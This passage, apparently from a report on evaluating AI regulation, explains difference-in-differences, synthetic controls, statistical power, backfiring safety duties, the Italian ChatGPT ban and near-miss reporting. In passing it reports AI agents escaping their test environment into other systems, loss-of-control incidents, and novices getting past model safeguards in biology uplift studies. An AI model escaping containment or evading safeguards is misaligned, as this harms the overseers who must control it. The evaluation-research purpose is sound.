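In the invented example of New York's chatbot notice, the number of people harmed rose from 300 to 382 in a year. If harm in a similar state without the notice rose from 300 to 400, the estimated effect is

(382 − 300) − (400 − 300) = −18,

or 18 fewer people harmed.

This works only if both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. Whether it holds can depend on the units. Suppose the comparison state is half the size, and harm there rose from 150 to 200. Harm still grew by a third, but the formula now gives 82 − 50 = +32, wrongly suggesting that the notice increased harm. Comparing growth rates gives the right answer, since 382 ÷ 300 is 4.5% less than 200 ÷ 150. An evaluator should choose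 the units before seeing the results.

Nobody can fully verify the parallel-trends assumption, but researchers usually check whether outcomes in the two places followed similar trends before the rule. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that this check often misses real differences, especially when data is scarce, and that trends can match for years and then diverge for a reason unrelated to the rule.

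Difference-in-differences also assumes that nobody reacts to the rule before it starts and that the rule does not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is usually false for frontier AI laws, because large developers tend to offer the same model across the country. If SB 53 makes a developer test a model more carefully, people in Texas benefit as much as people in California, and a comparison of the two states will show no effect even if the law works well. The method is more promising for rules on people who use AI locally, such as employers and political campaigns, or on products that companies adapt to each state. Economists have used it to study privacy laws and Italy's temporary ban of ChatGPT in 2023.

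With only one or two places under the rule, the usual calculations of uncertainty can be badly wrong, as Roth and colleagues point out. An evaluator must also decide whether to average over states or over people, because the two averages measure different things and can differ. Baker and colleagues use the example of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that 22 American states expanded in 2014. California was one of those states, but it had over a quarter of their working-age adults.

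### Laws that start at different dates

When many states pass similar laws over several years, the evaluator can make more comparisons, but some are misleading. Suppose a law reduces harm by 10 units in its first year and by 30 in its second, as officials get better at enforcing it. State A adopts it in year 1 and state B in year 2.

| | Harm in state A | Harm in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 100 |
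| Year 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 70 | 90 |

In year 1, harm fell by 10 in A and did not change in B, which gives the correct effect of −10. In year 2, someone might study B's new law by using A as the comparison. Harm fell by 10 in B and by 20 in A that year, so the formula gives −10 − (−20) = +10. This estimate makes the law look harmful, even though it has reduced harm in both states from the start.

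Roth and colleagues call this a "forbidden" comparison, because state A is still responding to its own law. Two-way fixed effects, the regression most researchers used for decades, mixes such comparisons with sound ones and can give an estimate with the wrong sign. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each state only with states that do not yet have the law, then averaging the results. In the example, no such state is left by year 2, and the same will happen with AI laws if most states adopt them.

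One advantage of staggered adoption is that researchers can partly test some versions of the parallel-trends assumption, which they can't test when everyone adopts a rule at once (*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, 2025).

### Interrupted time series

A rule that covers everyone at once, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models, may leave evaluators only the past to compare with. An interrupted time series compares the trends before and after the rule's starting date. Campbell ranked this below the other designs. In the later textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), Shadish, Cook and Campbell called it one of the most powerful alternatives to a true experiment, especially with extra features such as a comparison group or a second starting date. Their example has both.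 Trends in road deaths changed in San Diego and in Arizona when new driving laws took effect there, six months apart, but did not change at those times in El Paso, Texas, which had no new law. The evidence would be much weaker without El Paso and the second starting date.

The design can detect only an abrupt change, since the effect of a rule that works gradually looks like any other trend. It also needs a long series that officials record in the same way throughout. When Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because officers began to record complaints they had previously left out. Recorded murders hardly changed. AI incident laws create a more severe version of this problem, because there may be no official series at all before the law.

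Fast progress in AI makes it harder to tell whether a rule caused a change. Developers release new models every few months, so almost any date a rule takes effect will be close to a release that could have changed the outcome by itself. An evaluator is more likely to isolate the rule's effect by using outcomes that hospitals, courts or police were already recording, and a comparison group that had the same new models but not the rule.

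### When two events coincide

If no single place resembles the one with the rule, researchers can combine several into a weighted average that followed the same path before the rule. This is called a synthetic control. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applied this method to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on April 28, 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected weekly posts from three websites between November 2024 and September 2025. For each site, they used other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake material people would have posted if nothing had happened.

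Posting of deepfakes did not fall below that estimate on any of the sites, and over the period it rose. But a week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down when a service provider dropped it. Its users may have moved to the other sites, so the shutdown could account for the entire increase there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat the vote and the shutdown as one event. British regulators had also begun to enforce a new online safety law in March, and on one site the increase started before the vote.

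The study is decent evidence that the combined events did not suppress deepfakes on these three sites. It provides little evidence about whether the Act works, particularly since platforms did not have to comply with its takedown duty until May 2026. It also can't show whether the total across all sites rose or fell, because the count omits the posts that would have appeared on MrDeepfakes.

### State laws on AI in election campaigns

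Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Most require a label, but Texas and Minnesota prohibit the content. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined whether these laws were associated with what campaigns produced. They began with 12,977 candidates who ran for federal, state or city office from 2023 to 2025, and collected text and images from campaign websites, posts on X and emails.

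The team used a commercial detector, Pangram, for text and an OpenAI model for images. These flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. Both tools make mistakes. On 340 images that other researchers had classified, the image model's labels matched theirs 78.3% of the time, and it missed AI images more often than it raised false alarms. The team combined the results into a score for each candidate, from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). In 2024 the average score was about 0.06 in most kinds of race.

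The study used two-way fixed effects to estimate the association between the laws and candidates' use of AI. This method removes differences between states that stay constant, such as political culture, and changes that affect all states in a given year, such as better AI tools. It then estimates whether candidates in a state used less AI once its law was in force, relative to the change elsewhere. Fourteen states changed status during the study, which allowed a before-and-after comparison.

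| Candidates | Estimated difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| City | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

A 95% interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The federal interval excludes zero, so federal candidates seem to have used less AI where a law applied. The difference of 0.035 is over half the average score of a candidate for the House of Representatives in 2024.

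The federal result is fragile, though. By the study's count, only 18 of its federal candidates ran in 2023 or 2025, and all the others ran in 2024. A state whose federal candidates all ran in the same election provides no before-and-after comparison. The estimate must therefore depend on very few people in very few states, which makes the usual intervals unreliable. The team reran the analysis in several ways and got similar results, but most of those checks reuse the same few elections. The study also uses the method that Roth and colleagues warn about when laws start at different dates.

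A simpler regression in the same study points the other way. Candidates scored 0.003 higher under labelling laws than under no law, and 0.009 higher under prohibitions. Both differences were statistically significant. The results most likely differ because the simpler regression gives each state its own starting level but pulls those levels towards the average, so it can attribute part of a lasting difference between states to their laws. This problem is especially severe for prohibitions because neither Texas nor Minnesota changed status during the study. The 0.009 therefore mostly reflects how candidates there differ from candidates elsewhere, which may have nothing to do with the law. States may also have passed laws because AI was already spreading in their campaigns, just as Connecticut cracked down because deaths were high. The two regressions also used somewhat different candidates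 and different rules for deciding who was covered, which could explain some of the gap.

Even a perfect comparison would have trouble with this outcome measure. At least 16 of the 26 laws apply only to deceptive content, while the score counts all AI content, including a harmless paragraph about road repairs that a volunteer wrote with a chatbot. Suppose 2% of campaigns' AI content is deceptive and a law cuts that by half, which would be a great success. The average score would fall by

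0.06 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0006,

about seventy times less than the margin of error on the estimate for all candidates. The study also left out video, where many of the most deceptive fakes appear. And a campaign can obey a labelling law by adding a label, without producing any less AI content. A better measure for these laws would be the share of deceptive items that carry a label, although someone would then have to judge which items are deceptive.

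Gueorguieva and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour. The team left about 45% of candidates out of the analysis because it found no content to score. If a law led nervous campaigns to take material down, some of the candidates it affected most could be missing. The researchers sensibly offer the figures as a baseline for later elections.

### What an experiment on labels can show

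An experiment avoids most of these problems by studying one step in the causal chain. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For a randomly chosen half, the article ended with a line attributing the report to ChatGPT and a small "AI" icon. The article was otherwise the same.

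People who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more. The label had no measurable effect on their support for basic income or their general concern about misinformation. Because the label was assigned at random, the researchers can attribute the lower ratings to it with some confidence. The sample was drawn at random from British addresses, so the result should hold for the wider public better than results from volunteers would.

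It may not hold for long, however. The label mattered much less to the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The reported figures imply a drop of about 0.08 points for this group and 0.24 for the rest. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when another survey found that only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT. If familiarity weakens the label's effect, that effect is probably smaller today.

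The experiment shows how a label affects people who read it, but a labelling law can have that effect only if campaigns add labels, and mostly they do not. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one campaign website that disclosed AI use, and no disclosure in 505 posts with images that their detector had flagged. Many of those posts may not have needed a label by law.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, summarises experiments in which labels informed users but also reduced belief in true claims and increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. Other studies it cites found that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives campaigns a reason to omit the label. An experiment that shows each person one article cannot measure the combined effect of these responses across an election. To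 estimate a law's effect, an evaluator would need to know how often campaigns use labels, how many voters notice them, and how those voters judge unlabelled content.

### How many incidents it takes

A sound design can still fail for lack of data. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. Suppose an evaluator counts incidents over equal periods before and after a rule, and a fraction *r* of the original number remains afterwards. If the incidents are independent, the number needed in the earlier period is roughly

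3.92 ÷ (1 − √*r*)².

For a fall of 30%, *r* is 0.7 and the answer is about 147. Smaller effects need far more.

| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed before the rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46 |
| 30% | 147 |
| 20% | 352 |
| 10% | about 1,490 |
| 4.5% | about 7,600 |

The last row is the invented chatbot notice. At 300 cases a year, the evaluator would need about 25 years of data from before the notice and another 25 from after it. Connecticut also had too little data. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of 12.3%, Campbell and Ross would have needed data on about 960 deaths in the earlier period, or three years' worth at the 1955 rate, but the governor's comparison used one year.

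These figures are optimistic. AI incidents often come in clusters, as when one flaw let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment and into other systems. If incidents came in groups of five, the evaluator would need five times as many incidents. Using a comparison state removes trends that both states share but adds that state's random variation, which raises the 147 to roughly 270 in each state. For harms that happen once in several years, evaluators can't realistically count enough cases and need other methods.

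### Why "no detectable effect" is not "no effect"

A study that lacks power will usually find no clear effect, whether or not the rule works. In the election study, the estimate for all candidates was close to zero, but its interval runs from −0.059 to 0.023. The average score was about 0.06, so the interval includes effects ranging from eliminating nearly all AI content to increasing it by over a third, and the estimate doesn't show that the laws do nothing.

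The study's summary makes this mistake when it reports "no effect" on state and city races. The estimate for state candidates was −0.026, three quarters the size of the federal estimate. The federal interval just excludes zero and the state interval just includes it, but the estimates are close enough that the true effects could easily be the same. The data therefore does not show that the laws influenced federal candidates but not state candidates.

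An evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by calculating, before the study begins, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and publishing that figure with the result. For example, the evaluator could write, "We found no effect, and would probably have missed anything smaller than a 40% fall." A legislator could then see that the result is not a good reason to repeal the rule, which may be working, or to claim that the rule has been shown to work.

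When there are too few incidents to detect a change, it can help to measure an earlier effect of the rule, such as whether people use a chatbot less. Suppose 5% of users would cut back without a notice and 15% would after seeing one. A randomised test could detect that difference with about 140 users in each group, and an operator could run it in a month. The test would not show that cutting back reduces self-harm, so the evaluator would need separate evidence for that.

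## Checking for side effects and rules that backfire

A study can show correctly that a rule reduced the harm it was aimed at, and still miss harm that the rule caused elsewhere. The invented chatbot notice cut harm by 4.5%. Suppose it also annoyed 2.2% of users so much that they moved to a foreign chatbot with no safeguards, where their risk was three times as high. Compared with its old level, total harm would be

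0.978 × 0.955 + 0.022 × 3 = 1.00,

which is no improvement at all. An evaluator who counted only cases on the regulated chatbots would report a fall of 6.6%. That is better than the notice's real effect on the people who stayed, because the people who left are missing from the count.

### Where the harm can go

The simplest side effect is that people switch to unregulated products. To detect this, an evaluator should measure use and harm across all similar products, including those the rule doesn't cover.

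Companies can also escape a rule by changing a product just enough to fall outside it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Yew and colleagues expect similar moves under the EU AI Act, though they had little direct evidence because the Act was new. For example, a company might add a human who approves whatever the software recommends, then argue that the product is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system. An evaluator could count the products for which companies claim each exemption before and after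 a rule, and check whether the products themselves changed.

A company may also leave the market or never enter it. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The evaluator should record exits, new entries and how much later products launch in some places than in others, along with how many people used the lost products and what they used instead.

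A safety rule can shift responsibility from one firm to another. If a law makes hospitals responsible for the AI tools they use, the companies that build the underlying models may do less testing. The evaluator therefore needs to know what each firm in the supply chain spends on safety and how safe the finished product is.

People who feel protected may take more risks. A recruiter who hears that a hiring tool has passed an audit might stop reading the rejected applications. An evaluator could measure how often people check or overrule the tool, and what happens to people the rule does not protect.

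A rule can lead companies to disclose less. SB 53 may do this by rewarding vaguer safety frameworks. An evaluator could compare saved versions of each framework and count the commitments specific enough for an outsider to check, such as a named test with a pass mark.

### How researchers settled an argument about seat belts

The best-known claim that a safety rule made people careless is about cars. In the late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the equipment had not reduced deaths at all. He used earlier trends to project how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many had actually died. He argued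 that drivers who felt safer drove faster or less carefully, so the equipment saved some car occupants but more pedestrians were killed.

Peltzman's totals depended on his projection, but others could test his explanation without it. If drivers had become careless, more people outside the car should have been hurt, since seat belts don't protect pedestrians.

Leon Robertson checked this in 1981 with newer federal records that identified the vehicles in each fatal crash, which let him separate cars built under the standards from older cars and from trucks that the standards did not cover. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978, and found no offsetting rise in deaths among pedestrians and other road users. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied mandatory seat belt laws, which American states had adopted at different times. In 2003 they reported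 that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it put others at greater risk.

There is still some evidence for Peltzman's mechanism. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racing drivers are paid to drive as fast as they can, so the finding may not apply to most commuters. The evidence now strongly suggests that car safety rules saved lives, and that riskier driving offset at most part of the benefit. Reaching that conclusion took almost thirty years, better records and laws with different starting dates.

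### A model in which a weak rule reduces safety

There is no comparable body of evidence on shifted responsibility, but there is a mathematical model of it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second firm, here called the adapter, that turns it into a product for a particular field such as medicine. The mathematical model is a game with four steps.

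1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
3. The adapter sees this and decides how much safety to add. Its minimum applies to the finished product, so the developer's contribution counts towards it.
4. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either firm has walked away, both get nothing.

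In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Suppose revenue equals total safety, the firms split it evenly, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *a* and the adapter adds *b*, then

developer's profit = 0.5 × (*a* + *b*) − *a*²,

adapter's profit = 0.5 × (*a* + *b*) − *b*².

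Without a rule, each firm does best by adding 0.25, so total safety is 0.50. The developer earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875. If the developer added nothing, the adapter would still add only 0.25, so total safety would halve and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach 0.40, when products already reach 0.50. The developer can now add no safety and rely on the law to make the adapter supply the full 0.40. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it spent on safety and comes out ahead. The adapter still makes a small profit, so it stays. The rule therefore lowers total safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

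The same formulas give the results of other duties:

| Minimum duty | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 on the adapter | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 on the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
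| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a duty on the adapter alone backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower duty changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back. A duty above 0.50 raises safety, but above 2.00 the product disappears because neither firm can make it profitably. A duty on the developer alone never backfires in this model. Weak duties on both firms can backfire.

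Strong enough duties on both can leave both firms better off, as in the last row. Each firm would add more safety if it could be sure that the other would too, but without a rule the adapter has no reason to keep a promise to do so once the developer has done its part. The law makes that promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

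Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general shape, some weak duty on the adapter backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They show that this also holds when the firms invest in performance as well as safety, provided that each firm would have invested in both without a rule. In their simulations of 49,686 games, letting the firms bargain over the split did not remove the problem.

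The paper's results are theoretical and use no data from real companies. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers reward safety, that every firm obeys the law, and that safety is a single quantity that the adapter can only increase. The last assumption is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. It also seems more realistic for the accuracy of medical advice than for a model's knowledge of weapons, which a hospital software firm could hardly remove. Most of the analysis has only one adapter, so it leaves open what happens when several compete.

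To test the model, an evaluator would need to find a duty that fell mainly on adapters and compare measurements from before and after it took effect. The evaluator could run the same safety tests on the developers' models and the finished products, and ask both kinds of firm what they spent. The model predicts that developers' models would become less safe and that finished products would cluster exactly at the legal minimum. Products in fields without the duty could serve as a comparison only if they used different underlying models, because a developer that cut back on safety would make all its customers' products less safe.

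Existing laws offer few chances to do this. New York City's Local Law 144 binds only employers, but it sets no minimum score. Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced, placed duties on both developers and the firms that used their systems. To avoid the backfire, a legislature would also have to know how safe products would be without the rule, since that level separates a weak duty from a useful one.

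### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban lasted four weeks. Economists could use it to study side effects because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries had no ban. They applied difference-in-differences to public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

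Within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% in the first two business days. Their data covered over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output as the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance was only 2.4% on average, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any of the four measures for other users. With eight independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck is about one in three.

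The same economists replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. Users closed fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. The 50% figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of the ban's effect on output.

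A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Less experienced users gained the most output from having ChatGPT, which contradicts the finding that they did better without it.

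The longer window is more informative, since software takes weeks to write and the four days after the ban came just before Easter. But in both studies only Italy had the ban, so anything else unusual about Italy that month could look like an effect of it. One extra public holiday removes about 5% of a month's working days, nearly as much as the 6.4% fall. A sample of tens of thousands of users does not solve this problem, because they all lived through the same events. A modest loss of output seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

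The evidence that people looked for ways around the ban is clearer. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to build a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week they averaged 21 points above the synthetic control. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. People who search for VPNs don't necessarily use them, and neither measure shows how many people reached ChatGPT. Some probably did, so the studies may understate the effect of losing access completely.

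None of these papers measured privacy, which was the reason for the ban. OpenAI regained access to Italy after it let users object to the use of their data for training and added an age check. Someone deciding whether these protections justified a 6.4% loss of output for a month would need to know how many people used them and how much those people valued them.

### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that Italy enforced against OpenAI, took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied its effect on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by about half.

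A missing app matters only if someone would have used it, so the economists also modelled demand. They estimated that in the long run the GDPR would reduce both total app use and consumer surplus (the value users get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third. Much of this loss comes from apps that nobody created. Developers find it hard to predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts removes many future hits as well as failures.

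The before-and-after comparison is weaker than the one for Italy. The GDPR covers apps with European users wherever the developer is based, and the store is global, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare them with. Other changes in the store or the market in 2018 could have caused part of the fall. The long-run figures also depend on the economists' model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them.

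The study measures what users lost when apps disappeared but not what they gained in privacy, as the economists acknowledge. Some exits may have been beneficial. If a torch app that secretly sold its users' locations shut down because the law prohibited this, the law worked as intended, but the app still counts as an exit. An evaluator could begin to separate beneficial exits from harmful ones by checking what personal data each app collected before it left and whether its users moved to an app that collected less.

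## Evaluating rules against rare and catastrophic harms

Counting harms before and after a rule takes effect helps evaluate the rule only if the harms happen often enough to compare the two periods. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, and California could go many years without one whether or not the law reduces the risk.

### How little a quiet period shows

Suppose a disaster is expected 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average, and a rule that works would halve that rate to 0.05. If disasters strike independently at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of having none in *t* years is

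e^(−*rt*).

The chance of no disaster over three years is 0.74 if the rule is useless and 0.86 if it works. Three years without a disaster are therefore only 0.86 ÷ 0.74 = 1.16 times more likely under a working rule. An evaluator who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to 54%.

A ratio of 20 would move the same evaluator from 50% to 95%. Because the ratio grows as e^(0.05*t*), that takes ln 20 ÷ 0.05, or about 60 years without a disaster. Rarer disasters take longer still:

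| Disasters expected per year without the rule | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 20, if the rule halves the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 600 |

A disaster would not settle the matter either, though the press would probably call the rule a failure. Exactly one disaster in three years is 0.58 times as likely under the working rule as under the useless one, so it would lower the evaluator's probability that the rule works from 50% to 37%.

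The 60-year figure is also valid only if the underlying risk stays constant, and AI models change every few months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an absence of incidents under a restriction is weak evidence for relaxing it, because it doesn't show that development would be safe without the restriction.

Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty. Their target for catastrophic failures is around one per billion flight-hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, points out that nobody shows an aircraft meets this target by flying a billion hours without a crash. Engineers instead estimate how often smaller failures occur and how they could combine. An evaluator of AI safety rules has to do something similar.

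### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US requires evidence that a reactor design's expected rate of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). Confirming that figure with 95% confidence would take over 300 years without such an accident at any of the country's roughly 95 reactors. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied near misses, which it calls precursors, using the method described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

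1. Plants must report certain kinds of event, and NRC staff screen every report.
2. If an event looks serious, analysts use a computer model of that plant to work out what else would have had to go wrong for the core to be damaged, and how likely that was.
3. The result is a probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor at one in a million or more. At one in 1,000, it goes into the agency's reports to Congress.

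The reports include small mistakes. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the backup equipment was out for maintenance, and for four minutes neither half of an emergency cooling system was available. The plant reported it, and the NRC judged the risk very low. Two months later a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. Analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million, which was high enough for the event to count.

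Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault that the plant had not covered in any report.

Near misses help because

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster.

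Suppose there are 40 near misses a year and each has a 0.25% chance of becoming a disaster, which gives 0.1 disasters a year, as in the earlier example. An evaluator needs about 46 incidents before a rule to have a good chance of detecting a 50% fall. At 40 a year, that takes about 14 months of data before the rule and 14 months after it, instead of 60 years.

This works only if the 0.25% stays the same. A rule that prevented the 20 most harmless near misses would halve the count and hardly change the risk. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Engineers found damaged seals after several space shuttle flights, and managers took each safe return as reassurance until a seal failure destroyed *Challenger* in 1986.

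The NRC uses its precursor data partly to judge whether its own programmes work. Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors between 2015 and 2024 and concluded that the agency's oversight remained effective. That conclusion is stronger than the data supports, because precursors might have stayed just as rare under weaker oversight. Two of the decade's 74 precursors also made up about 65% of the total risk, so one event more or less could have changed that total substantially. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators reached 16 in three years, equal to the highest number in the programme's history, although that trend was not statistically significant.

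### Near misses in AI

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Incident reporting laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. There is material to collect, though. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists 22 incidents, most from between April and July 2026. Information about them often came late. In one Australian case, the developer took 54 days to detect what had happened and another 44 to disclose it.

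The NRC's method needs reports of events and a model that estimates the probability that each event would lead to catastrophe. Better reporting would supply the first, but no one has a trustworthy model for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with the nuclear industry's. In judging the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena pointed to the many steps between it and mass death. A nuclear analyst would have listed those steps and estimated the probability of each. Until someone can do that for AI, evaluators who count near misses can't tell which ones matter.

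Near-miss data also depends on people being willing to report. Aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators in separate organisations. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

### Intermediate steps and tests of safeguards

An evaluator can also measure something that would have to happen before a disaster. Before a terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon, the AI would have to help someone without training do difficult biology. Uplift studies measure this help by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models did much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without it, and often did as well as experts or better. The models' safeguards did little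 to stop them.

If a law then required stronger safeguards, an evaluator could repeat the study and see whether fewer novices succeeded. A few hundred participants could be enough.

A rule may prevent a step thought to lead to a harm without preventing the harm itself. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats died more often. In a later randomised trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

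Doing well at biology on a computer may likewise be a poor guide to skill in a laboratory. The research group Active Site tested laboratory skill directly in a randomised trial in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak would be only about twice as likely. An evaluator who assumed that risk rises in proportion to uplift would have predicted that it would be five times as likely.

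Tests of safeguards are more informative when the safeguard fails. One novice who gets dangerous instructions in an afternoon shows that the safeguard is unreliable. If 100 novices all fail, the true success rate among people like them could still be about 3%. A determined attacker may also be more skilled or patient, and the testers may try the wrong things. In the biology study, refusing to answer was often less effective than giving plausible but wrong information, so a test that only counted refusals could rank the safeguards in the wrong order.

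### Asking experts

When there is no data, an evaluator can ask experts how likely a disaster is with and without the rule. Structured methods reduce some common problems, such as overconfidence and deference to whoever speaks first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The group discusses its disagreements, each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the results without requiring the experts to agree.

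The method takes weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For that one risk model, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and a rationale for every one.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The difference is large, but nobody could check it by waiting, because even 250 years without such an epidemic would be only about 20 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

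Evaluators can check shorter-term predictions. In the Active Site trial, "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. An evaluator should therefore include good forecasters as well as specialists, and publish each person's record on questions with known answers. However, someone who predicts a laboratory trial well may still be wrong about epidemics.

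### Safety cases

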